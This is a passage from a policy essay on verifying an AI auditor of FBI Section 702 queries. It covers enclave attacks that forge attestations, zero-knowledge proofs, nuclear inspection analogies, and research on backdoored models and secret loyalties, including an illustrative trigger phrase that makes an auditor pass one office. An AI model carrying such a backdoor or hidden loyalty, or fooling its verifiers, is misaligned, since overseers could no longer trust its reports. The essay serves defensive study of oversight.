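Physical security would be the hardest part to negotiate. A tap is useless if the agency can run a second cable around it, so Cankaya assumes guards, controlled entry and inspections of the wiring. An intelligence agency would have to let cleared congressional inspectors into its computer rooms. It might accept this more readily than a foreign rival would, because it and Congress could agree on an American manufacturer and on inspectors whom the government had already vetted. They would also need a procedure for handling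 mismatched fingerprints, since a hardware fault can cause a mismatch as easily as cheating can. These measures would not cover a copy of the data on a machine that the inspectors did not know about.

### Records that somebody else holds

In 2016 authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of wiretapping a love interest and forging judges' signatures to keep the wiretap going for about a year. Frankle and colleagues cite the case as a reason to treat investigators as possible cheats. The forged orders looked genuine to whoever received them, but the courts had no matching originals. Routinely comparing the recipients' orders with court records would probably have exposed the scheme within weeks.

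The same comparison could work for Section 702 collection. Companies know which email addresses and phone numbers the government has told them to monitor, and the agencies are supposed to have a written explanation for each one. The company and the agency could both load their lists into a secure enclave, which would report only how many entries appeared on just one list. An entry on the company's list with no explanation in the agency's files would point to collection that the agency had not recorded. Companies are ordered to keep these demands secret, so a statute would have to let them take part. They may also be reluctant, because they often find it cheaper to cooperate with the government than to question it.

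Companies cannot help check the records of searches, because the searches take place inside the agency after the data has arrived. Court files might help check some, such as the FBI's 1,081 searches for evidence it had to disclose in court. Each of these should correspond to a real case, and a clerk could check that the case exists. When one agency passes data to another, both should have a record of the transfer.

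An agency's security office may hold another useful set of records. The CIA monitored all activity on the Senate reading room's network as a routine defence against spies. In 2014 its investigators used this data to identify the Senate employee who had first opened the disputed files, and to find that others had begun sharing and printing them in November 2010. If the FBI keeps similar data on its own analysts, an auditor could compare it with the query log. This would be weaker evidence than a company's records, because the FBI would hold both the data and the log, but anyone hiding a query would have to falsify two systems run by different offices.

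### What only a person can report

Some conduct leaves no record. A supervisor can give an improper order in a corridor, and an officer at a secret prison can choose not to write things down. The overseer then depends on witnesses, few of whom have recently reached Congress through the official procedure for urgent concerns.

Insiders who report problems also take a risk. In 2014 the CIA filed a crimes report on Senate employees who had full clearances and were doing their jobs, which Feinstein saw as a potential attempt to intimidate them. The official who sent it had been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the detention programme, and the committee's study mentioned him by name more than 1,600 times. A junior CIA analyst would have had far less protection than a senator's staff.

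An auditor would make tips about gaps in the records safer and more useful. An employee who knows that a system keeps no log, or that a second database exists, could tell the committee without revealing any target or source. The committee could then add that system to the audit plan and demand its records. The law should let employees send these tips to the committee's cleared staff without going through the agency or the Director of National Intelligence.

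## Running the auditor on hardware both sides can trust

Even if the records are complete and genuine, technicians could swap the model, edit the prompt or change the answer without the committee noticing, because the auditor has to run on a computer in the agency's building.

The usual remedy is a secure enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so an administrator who controls the rest of the machine should see only scrambled data. The processor also signs an attestation, a statement of exactly what the enclave is running. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that uses enclaves for AI companies and outside evaluators who distrust each other. The company keeps its model's weights secret, the evaluator keeps its test questions secret, and a third party may own the computer. Most of the steps carry over to an intelligence audit, although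 there the model does the testing instead of being tested.

### An audit inside a secure enclave

Suppose the committee and the FBI have signed an audit plan for a year of US-person queries. The audit would run like this:

1. The FBI starts the enclave from a basic software image that both sides have read. The enclave creates a pair of keys, and the chip signs a fingerprint of the image together with the public key. The committee compares this fingerprint with that of its own copy. If they match, the model's vendor and the committee use the public key to encrypt the weights, the prompt and the audit code, and send them in.
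2. The enclave decrypts these files and computes a fingerprint of each. The committee checks the fingerprints against the audit plan.
3. The chip signs the new fingerprints with a secret key that should never leave it. The committee checks the signature using the manufacturer's public key. A valid signature shows that a genuine chip made the statement, provided nobody has stolen the secret key.
4. The FBI sends in its records, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave compares them with the fingerprints in the committee's ledger and reports any that are missing or altered.
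5. The model judges the queries one at a time. The committee cannot watch, so it relies on the earlier checks. A sandbox, a walled-off area inside the enclave, stops the model and the audit code from altering the fingerprints.
6. A short program blocks any answer that the plan does not permit. The chip signs the answer together with the fingerprints of the model, prompt and records, and the committee checks this signature too. The committee should also supply a fresh random number for the chip to sign, or the FBI could send last year's answer again.
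7. The enclave shuts down and erases its memory, so the next audit starts with nothing left over from this one. The committee cannot see this happen, but the FBI has the stronger interest in it.

The final signature ties an answer to a particular model, prompt and set of records, but it would be just as valid if the model had misread half the justifications. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, which answered only 51.4 per cent of the questions correctly in a general knowledge test. The attestation showed which model produced that score but did not make its answers more accurate.

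The same model scored 58.9 per cent on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for running large models. Part of the gap probably came from compressing the model to fit into the enclave's memory. This matters to an overseer because a compressed model has different weights and therefore a different fingerprint. If the committee tested the full model and then ran a compressed copy, it would have tested a different model from the one it ran. Schnabl and colleagues' design lets an enclave compress the model and attest that the small model came from the large one, but this does not show that the small model judges equally well.

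The prototype was slow because its enclave had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second and $0.12 on a GPU without an enclave. If the auditor wrote 300 tokens about each of 7,413 queries, the prototype would take two weeks and cost about $130, while the GPU would take about three hours.

Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that enclave protection on Nvidia's B200 chips reduced a language model's output speed by only 1 to 3 per cent when engineers configured the software well, and by 30 to 40 per cent with standard settings. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but even a 40 per cent reduction would hardly matter for an annual audit.

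### A model as the trusted third party

An enclave can keep two parties' secrets from each other, but someone still has to decide whether a justification was good enough. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving that job to a capable model. The paper starts with a classic puzzle in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing what they own. They could each privately tell a friend they both trust. In the proposal, a model replaces the friend, and the two people agree beforehand on the model, the prompt, the form of the inputs (two whole numbers) and the permitted outputs ("first" or "second").

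Cryptography can already solve the millionaires' puzzle without an AI model. But nobody can write "reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence" as an exact mathematical function, so cryptography alone is little help with the hardest question in a Section 702 audit.

Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions for relying on the model. It must keep no memory between runs, so that a name from one audit cannot appear in the next. Information may enter and leave only by routes that both sides have agreed on and can verify. Both sides must consider the model capable and trustworthy enough for the task. They admit that this last condition makes their guarantees weaker than those of cryptography, which rest on mathematical problems that experts have studied for decades.

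The hardware did not fully meet the other two conditions either. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips could not keep data in the GPU's memory confidential or guarantee that it was erased after each run, so operators had to isolate the machine and switch it off and on again. This is inconvenient for a company serving customers all day, but it would matter little for an auditor that runs once a year.

Choosing between open and secret weights is harder. Shumailov and colleagues think full attestation is practical only when everyone can examine the model and the code around it. With secret weights, a matching fingerprint shows the committee only that the vendor has supplied the same file as before. But they warn that published weights help attackers prepare misleading inputs in advance. An FBI office with its own copy of the auditor could rewrite a weak justification until it passed. The committee could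 make this harder by approving several open models and choosing one at random on the day of the audit, although it would have to test all of them first.

### Why an intelligence agency is the hardest host

Cloud companies sell enclaves to customers who want protection from the company's own staff, but the company still contributes a good deal to security by guarding the building. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that physical attacks require somebody to install a device in the machine, so a well-guarded data centre resists them better. In an intelligence audit, the guards work for the agency being audited, so the legislature cannot rely on them to prevent these attacks.

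The agency's technicians are as skilled as any the committee could hire, and they would probably administer the machine. CIA technicians had administrator rights over the Senate staff's drive in 2014, and some recent attacks require little more than those rights.

Attacks on enclaves can be cheap. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) spent less than $1,000 on equipment that earlier work had priced at about $170,000. They obtained Intel's attestation keys from a machine that passed every check as fully up to date, then used the keys to sign false attestations. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running programs outside any enclave. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists ways an attacker might get the brief physical access its device needs: a dishonest technician, tampering during delivery, or a government that compels the owner to cooperate.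 An intelligence agency might be able to use all three. KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind the Battering RAM attack, also names government surveillance as a possible route and says the attack leaves no trace.

Some attacks need no special equipment. XCA's *Mior* (2026), from a group at ETH Zurich, describes one that can forge valid attestations using only the host's control over the machine. The attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), which also reports a second attack, Skyfall, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google. AMD gives its server chips a different signing key for each firmware version, so an outdated machine cannot pass as an updated one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the secret behind all these keys from the first generation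 of these chips.

| Attack | Access the attacker needed | Special equipment | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, from KU Leuven | Limited physical access | Under €50 | Protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail, from Chuang and colleagues | Physical access and control of the host's software | Under $1,000 | Forged attestations on Intel; secret keys on AMD |
| DDRop, from De Meulemeester and colleagues | One brief visit, then control of the host's software and firmware | $159 in parts | Forged attestations on Intel; interference with AMD enclaves |
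| Mior, from XCA | Control of the host's software and firmware | An ordinary add-on such as a graphics card | Forged attestations and altered memory on AMD |
| Skyfall, reported by The Hacker News | Control of the host's software | None | Protected data on AMD, including an encryption key |
| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | Software access | None | The root attestation secret of early AMD chips |

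The committee should worry most about forged attestations. The FBI already has its own records, so it would gain little by stealing them from an enclave. With a forged attestation, it could run a lenient model, or no model at all, and send the committee a false answer with a valid signature. It could also use some of these attacks to read a prompt the committee wanted to hide.

Manufacturers usually patch software attacks. AMD's fixes for Mior and Skyfall are dated August 2026, although as of mid-November it did not plan to give server makers the complete firmware for Mior until December. The committee can require a minimum firmware version in the audit plan and check it in the attestation. AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail, a physical attack, because its enclaves were never meant to withstand such attacks, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus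 Interposition* (2025). Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Nvidia likewise excludes sophisticated physical attacks on its GPUs, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). Chuang and colleagues expect attacks like theirs to remain possible for the foreseeable future, because the weakness lies in how the chips encrypt memory, which Intel cannot change with an update.

Attestation also reveals little about where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker could silently divert a connection from a genuine enclave to a compromised machine. The researchers tried seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A committee could check a genuine enclave and then send its secret prompt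 to a different computer.

The committee could partly defend against this by accepting attestations only from specific chips that its staff have seen in a particular room. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now keep lists of approved chips. The committee could also run the audit on enclaves from two manufacturers and compare the answers, so that the agency would have to defeat both. But Schnabl and colleagues note that the secrets would then be only as safe as the weaker enclave.

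Neither measure helps if the manufacturer cooperates with the agency. Anyone with the manufacturer's master signing key could forge any attestation, and an intelligence agency has more ways than most attackers to obtain one, by persuasion, legal pressure or theft. There is no evidence that an agency has rigged an enclave to deceive its legislature. Still, a committee that uses an AI auditor to avoid relying on the agency's assurances should not have to rely on them for the hardware.

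### A machine that reads every compartment

The agency also has reason to distrust the machine. Intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments so that a person who betrays one programme cannot expose the rest. An auditor checking compliance across a whole agency would have to read many compartments, and anyone who broke into its enclave might reach all of them. The attacks in the table would be as useful to a foreign spy or a technician cleared for only one compartment as to a manager hiding violations.

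This is a serious objection, and people who favour verification accept it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, warns that verification without restraint can expose sensitive information and concentrate information and power.

The agency could limit the danger by running a separate enclave for each compartment and letting only the totals leave. This would not affect most checks of approvals and justifications, since the auditor needs no memory from one query to the next. It would make some other things harder to check, such as whether an analyst had moved an improper search from one programme's database to another's.

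Custody of the machine is harder to settle, because the agency can best protect its records by keeping everyone else away from the hardware, but the committee cannot trust hardware that only the agency can access. A compromise would have to give each side some control over the machine and a chance to examine it.

### What nuclear inspectors have tried

Weapons inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. Before a country dismantles a nuclear warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to confirm that the warhead is real without learning how it works. One proposed solution is an information barrier, which *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2018) describes as a layer of electronics or software between the measurements and the inspector. The equipment measures the warhead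 in detail but shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail". An AI auditor that reads secret files and reports "compliant" is much like an information barrier that uses a language model.

Both sides have to check the equipment. The host, the country that owns the warhead, must certify that the device is safe and will not store or transmit secrets. The inspector must authenticate it, confirming that it works properly and that nobody has rigged it to accept a dummy warhead. The host will want to examine the device closely, perhaps without the inspector present, which would be an ideal opportunity to rig it.

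New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, had rules for equipment that inspectors brought with them. They had to send it to the host country 30 days before an inspection, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with an inspector present, and stored it between inspections. The equipment only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. The inspectors checked it mostly by holding a known radioactive source to the detector and seeing whether the count rose. Nobody could check a modern server in eight hours, though that may be enough time to examine a neutron counter.

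The same paper proposes a stronger test. The inspector feeds the device a long, secret series of random settings and records how it responds, then repeats the series after the host has had the device. Because radioactive sources are unpredictable, the two sets of responses never match exactly, even if nobody has tampered with the device, so the inspector looks for differences larger than chance would explain. In a demonstration with a gamma-ray detector, the method caught two kinds of tampering that a check of the main program's fingerprint would have missed.

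A committee could do this with invented FBI queries, running the same few thousand before and after the audit. Arms inspectors get their equipment back, but the FBI would never release a machine that had read its files, so the second run would have to take place in the FBI's building, with both sides watching, before anyone could undo any tampering. The test could still miss software that recognised the invented queries and gave false results only on real ones.

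Another approach is to make the device simple enough for both sides to inspect completely. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built one from about 500 common electronic parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to hold. It contains no software or digital chips. It counts only the neutrons that arrive within time windows agreed in advance and shows the total on a row of lights. In tests it distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which stood in for a dummy warhead. The raw signal, which could reveal a warhead's design, passes through only 15 of the parts, and inspectors can X-ray those parts or cut up samples of them.

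Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could still substitute a bad part in the factory or during delivery, and that their work does not cover the detector, power supply or cables. They also explain why digital barriers are so hard to trust. An ordinary chip contains millions of parts around 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray inspection to rule out hidden functions. A server running a language model has far more parts, and they are smaller.

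These difficulties help explain why countries have hardly used information barriers. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (Macdonald and Kemp, 2018), fear of leaks has kept any method of authenticating warheads out of practical use for more than fifty years. Treaties have instead counted missiles and bombers, which inspectors can see. Congress similarly counts US-person queries because it cannot easily judge the reasons for them.

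Macdonald and Kemp also show why a host may fear even a tiny answer. They divide what an inspector learns, on average, into two parts:

learning = *I*(Θ; *X*) + *D*(*p*<sub>true</sub>(*X*) ‖ *p*<sub>0</sub>(*X*))

Here Θ is the secret and *X* is the result the inspector sees. The first term measures how closely the result depends on the secret, and the host can calculate it. The second measures how wrong the inspector's expectations about the result were. The host can only guess this term, and it has no general upper limit. Suppose a foreign spy thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an agency searches a certain kind of data, and then sees a "yes". By this measure that answer carries about 10 bits, although a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit on average to someone whose expectations were accurate. So an agency may reasonably worry about who else sees a finding, even when the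 permitted answers are very short.

Some physicists have avoided the barrier by never collecting the secret data. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a test using neutron detectors that the host "preloads" in private with the reverse image of a genuine warhead. If the inspected object is identical, its image fills in the gaps and every detector shows the same total, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. To stop the host from matching a false preload to a dummy, the inspector decides at random which detectors to use on which object. With ten objects and a 10 per cent chance that any one mismatch escapes notice, a cheating host succeeds at most 1/10 + 0.1 × 9/10 = 19 per cent of the time, and repeating the test reduces this further. The team tested the idea on blocks of aluminium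 and steel instead of warheads.

The random choice is worth copying, although nobody can preload a detector with the reverse image of a lawful search. The committee could buy ten identical servers from ordinary stock, pick one at random on the day of the audit and have its technicians take the other nine apart. An audit of 7,413 queries might take only a few hours, so people from both sides could stay with the chosen machine throughout. The FBI could destroy its memory and storage afterwards. This procedure is far easier than guarding a permanent installation and would make most of the physical attacks in the table very risky, but it would not reveal a flaw that the manufacturer had built into every chip.

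Baker and colleagues favour a related arrangement for rival states, with small groups of computers that both sides physically secure together and separate monitoring devices that both have examined. They see untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for security features inside AI chips.

The analog barrier could be used at the end of the process. A language model cannot run on 500 parts, but a device that passes on one of forty permitted answers needs only six on-off signals. The FBI could X-ray such a device and confirm that nothing else could get through it. That would largely settle the agency's worry about leaks through this route, leaving the two sides to argue about the committee's worry that the answer might not be true.

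### Proving the computation instead of guarding the machine

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the machine. The agency would run the auditor on any computer and give the committee a mathematical proof that the agreed model had produced the answer. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes how such systems work for companies that want to prove which model served a customer.

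The vendor first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which acts as a fingerprint. Software then rewrites the model's calculation as a very long series of additions and multiplications, with lookup tables for the steps that do not fit this form. If *C* is the whole calculation, *x* the public inputs, *w* the secret inputs and *y* the answer, the agency proves that it knows some *w* for which *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*. For an intelligence audit, *w* would include both the weights and the FBI's record, and *C* would also check that each matched its published fingerprint.

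In the method Sanjaya and colleagues use, the committee checks the calculation without repeating it, starting from the answer and working backwards through the model's layers. At each layer it picks random numbers, and the agency has to give results that are consistent with them. An agency that lied about one layer would almost certainly have to keep lying about each earlier one, until it made a false claim about the inputs that conflicted with the commitments.

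A valid proof holds regardless of who guarded the building, whether the firmware was up to date or what the chip's manufacturer might have done. The committee still has to trust the records and the model's judgement, just as it would with an enclave. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes such proofs as evidence that an auditor can use to decide whether somebody complied with a rule. It compares the danger of rigged AI systems to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars' software behaved differently during emissions tests. A proof would stop an agency from swapping in a different model for the test, but not from using an agreed model that somebody had trained to cheat.

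Making a proof still takes far more computation than the original calculation, typically 1,000 times as much or more according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). Sanjaya and colleagues measured an existing system on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Running the model on 64 tokens took 94.55 milliseconds, and proving the result took 147.7 seconds on a machine with 192 processor cores, about 1,560 times as long. Going from 64 to 256 tokens, still less than a page of text, raised the memory needed from 240 to 532 gigabytes. Their own method splits the proof into pieces that many cores can work on at once. It was up to 6.84 times faster, and making the pieces one after another cut peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1.

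Other systems can handle larger models. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites one that proves a 2,048-token run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, and another that takes 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion. At that rate, a 300-token answer about a single query would take more than 12 hours. The newest system, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), takes 41 to 59 seconds to make a proof and less than half a second to check it, but it certifies the outcome of a model's training, not each answer the model gives.

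The best current models are almost certainly much larger than 13 billion weights. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that proofs still take too much computation to use with the most advanced models, and reports that none of the four AI vendors it studied offered them. For now, a committee would have to choose between a weaker auditor whose work it could prove and a stronger one in an enclave. It could reduce this tradeoff by using the model only to judge the written reasons and leaving the mechanical questions to an ordinary program, whose work takes much less computation to prove.

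Anchuri and colleagues propose a check that needs less computation and takes milliseconds. The host commits to every intermediate number in the model's calculation. The checker then picks a random path from the output back to the input and confirms that each number on it follows from the ones before. In their experiments, this reliably exposed a host that had switched to a model with very different behaviour. It is less suited to detecting a subtle switch, such as to a version of the auditor that is only slightly more lenient towards the FBI. The check also reveals some of the numbers it examines, so it would need extra protection before anyone used it on classified files.

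Another drawback is that a proof hides secrets from the person checking it but not from the person making it. The FBI would have to hold the weights and read the prompt to make the proof. A vendor that wanted to hide its weights from the FBI, or a committee that wanted to hide its questions, would still need an enclave.

For an annual audit, the committee would have time to get full proofs of a sample. Scaramuzza and colleagues think full proofs make the most sense for occasional audits, since nobody is waiting for an instant answer. If each query and its answer fitted into 2,048 tokens, one machine would take about 77 days to prove all 7,413 at 15 minutes each, and about three days to prove 300. The FBI would first commit to the auditor's verdict on every query, and the committee would then choose the 300 at random. If the FBI had changed 41 verdicts from "not compliant" to "compliant",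 the sample would have about an 82 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and the FBI could not produce a valid proof for it.

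## Deciding whether to trust the model's weights

A valid proof or attestation would show the committee that the approved weights were used to judge the FBI's searches, but not what those weights had been trained to do. If a vendor's employee made the model lenient towards one FBI office before anyone took its fingerprint, the fingerprint would match at every later check.

The committee therefore also needs to know the model's history. *AI Integrity*, a report by Banerjee and Aarne (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that developers sign the weights at each stage of training, record the accompanying data and test results, and require more than one person to approve a release. This record, known as the model's provenance, would let an examiner confirm that the file in the enclave came from the version the vendor had tested.

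A complete record of training would need a huge amount of storage. Repeating a training run rarely produces exactly the same weights, so an examiner usually can't check the vendor's account that way. The vendor also keeps the record, so provenance protects a committee better against intruders and rogue employees than against a dishonest vendor.

### Three ways to overlook one office

Suppose someone wants the auditor to miss improper searches by one field office, Office A. Banerjee and Aarne describe three kinds of tampering that could achieve this.

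The simplest problem is systematic bias, in which the model always leans the same way. For example, the auditor might accept less factual support from Office A than from any other office. An examiner could expose this by giving the model a few hundred invented justifications twice, changing only the name of the office, and comparing the verdicts.

A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The auditor would judge Office A as strictly as everyone else unless a justification included, say, "consistent with established regional priorities", in which case it would answer "compliant". Testing the auditor with invented justifications would not expose the backdoor unless one of them contained the phrase. The trigger could also be in the prompt, so the committee has another reason to control every word of it.

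A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or body, called its principal, and may do so without a fixed trigger. An auditor loyal to the head of Office A might mark as compliant any searches that would embarrass its principal, while reporting harmless paperwork errors to make the office's overall figures look plausible.

xAI's chatbot Grok 4 gave a hint of this in July 2025. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, it consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI, which Musk founded, acknowledged the behaviour and called it unintended.

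Banerjee and Aarne thought that models could not yet scheme for a principal across many different situations, but might be able to soon. An auditor would need much less skill to help Office A, because it would only have to answer "compliant".

### Searching a model for a planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a hidden objective planted in a language model. One group prepared a model that pursued high scores from the system grading it and concealed this goal. Four other teams tried to identify the goal, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three succeeded. According to FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, and the team that could only query the model failed.

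A committee that rented a vendor's closed model would be in the same position as the losing team. But the result comes from only one model and four teams, which is thin evidence. It also does not show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the winners had both.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each of which had one of 14 hidden behaviours and had learned not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using only ordinary conversation and 58 per cent with its best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internal calculations did worse than this one, and some did worse than ordinary conversation.

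This seems to contradict the 2025 experiment, but the best tools still needed more access than a vendor's chat service may offer. Some made the model start its reply with words the investigator chose, or write the user's side of the conversation. The committee's contract should therefore guarantee this kind of access even if the vendor keeps the weights.

One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles the Office A problem. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this, and none of the tools for looking inside the model helped. But when the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

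A committee cannot use these success rates to decide how far to trust a clean result, because every model in the test had something planted in it and the agent always produced ten suspicions. The committee would need to know how often the same agent raises false alarms about models with nothing planted in them. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger investigator might find more.

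Narrow loyalties are harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) made models of three sizes that encouraged extreme acts benefiting one politician, but only when users already held certain extreme views. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the relevant conversations and almost never for a different politician. Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of exposing it without looking inside the models. None worked until the investigator knew which politician to ask about, and then the best method succeeded in only 17 per cent of attempts.

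Reading the training data worked better. When planted examples made up about 3 per cent of the data, an AI reviewer gave its highest concern rating to three items in a sample of 100, one of which was planted. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more careful attacker could disguise the data. They did not try methods that examine the weights.

A legislature can at least guess which principal a model might secretly serve. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that having a specific principal to look for gives defenders a starting point that they lack when a model develops bad goals by accident. For an FBI audit, the list might include the bureau's director, the President, the vendor and each field office. With 20 possible principals, 500 circumstances that might trigger the loyalty and 20 trials of each combination, an examiner would need 200,000 tests. Lamerton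 and Roger consider such an exhaustive search impractical for long conversations. It is much more feasible for an auditor that gives a short verdict on a short file, although somebody would still have to think of the right 500 circumstances.

Newer methods have done well on planted objectives. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models it used, after screening out six others that did not show their hidden behaviour clearly enough. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that searches a model's internal calculations for unusual concepts. The method ranked the planted objective first in all six runs, on two families of models. One of these objectives was to promote an invented dessert.

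The dessert test was easier than a committee's task because the method analysed conversations in which the model was already promoting the mousse. An examiner who had files on which the auditor favoured Office A would already have most of the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises a broader doubt about these experiments. Researchers created the hidden behaviours through narrow extra training, and it is unclear whether tools that find them would also find behaviours that arose naturally.

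### What the intelligence community's own research found

In 2019, IARPA, the research agency within the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, announced a programme to detect backdoors in finished models, because buyers often cannot see how a model was trained. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues describe the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

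The research teams mainly used two approaches. One was to look for statistical oddities in the weights. This is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has clean models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. The other was to work backwards from the model's behaviour to reconstruct the backdoor's trigger. This takes far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme.

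In one round on language models, four teams' detectors separated every backdoored model from the clean ones, but the backdoors in that round worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and was at worst about as good as guessing. Somebody protecting Office A could easily settle for a less reliable backdoor, because hiding only half of the office's violations would make it look average.

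Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because the models have so many possible inputs and a backdoor's trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They also found that nobody can reliably remove a backdoor and be sure the model is clean. A committee that found a backdoor should discard the model rather than accept a repaired version.

The programme also found that models pick up similar weaknesses by accident, from misleading patterns in their training data. If examiners found that the auditor passed almost anything containing the word "counterterrorism", they might be unable to tell whether somebody had planned this. The committee should reject the model either way, but it should be slow to accuse the vendor.

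Trigger reconstruction has since improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a method that caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion weights, and the method mainly looks for fixed triggers. The same paper cites tests in which simple detectors read a model's internal state as it ran and recognised when it was about to misbehave, with over 99 per cent accuracy by one standard measure. An auditor could run with such a detector attached, but somebody would need access to the weights to build the detector.

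There are proven limits on any examiner's ability to detect backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find certain backdoors just by querying a model. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that some backdoors are undetectable even to an examiner with all the weights and unlimited computing power. Their proof covers a particular network design that ordinary language models do not use, which includes a first layer of fixed random numbers.

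In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) shows that this kind of perfect concealment is impossible for the backdoors that most research on language models has studied. A defender with the weights can reconstruct the rule behind such a backdoor, but needs as many known examples of the trigger as the attacker used. A committee would start with none, but it might collect some if its human reviewers kept finding bad justifications from Office A that the auditor had passed. It should therefore keep every such file.

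### Where the committee could get a model

The committee has four main options.

| Source | Cost | Capability | What the committee could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor's closed model | A licence and a secure installation | Usually the best available | Only its replies, unless the contract allows more |
| An open-weight model | Little or nothing for the model, but the committee pays for setup and testing | Usually somewhat behind the best closed models | All the weights, but seldom the training data |
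| A model trained for the legislature | Enormous from scratch; moderate if adapted from an open model | Probably well behind from scratch; close to the original if adapted | Everything from scratch; if adapted, the weights and the added training data |
| Several models from different makers | The cost of each model, including a separate examination | Depends on the models chosen | Depends on the models chosen |

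Examining a model would probably cost much more than running it, and the committee would have to repeat at least part of the examination whenever it changed models.

A closed model would probably make the fewest honest mistakes. The vendor could let a few examiners study the weights on its premises under a confidentiality agreement, an arrangement Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Only the highest would rule out serious deception by the company, and they say the top two are not yet feasible. So even with generous access, a committee would have to trust the vendor to some extent.

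With an open-weight model, the committee can run any test without asking permission, and outside researchers can look for problems too. But few people know what went into the weights. Banerjee and Aarne report that a single security researcher planted a way around the safety rules of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Several other strong open models are also Chinese, and a US committee would find it hard to defend using one to read FBI files.

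Training a model from scratch would let the legislature check all the data, which was the most effective defence in Lamerton and Roger's tests. But it would probably cost too much, and the model would be worse at judging difficult justifications. Adapting an open model is much cheaper, but in a 2024 experiment that FAI describes, simple attempts to train away a hidden trigger failed, so an adapted model could inherit a backdoor from the original.

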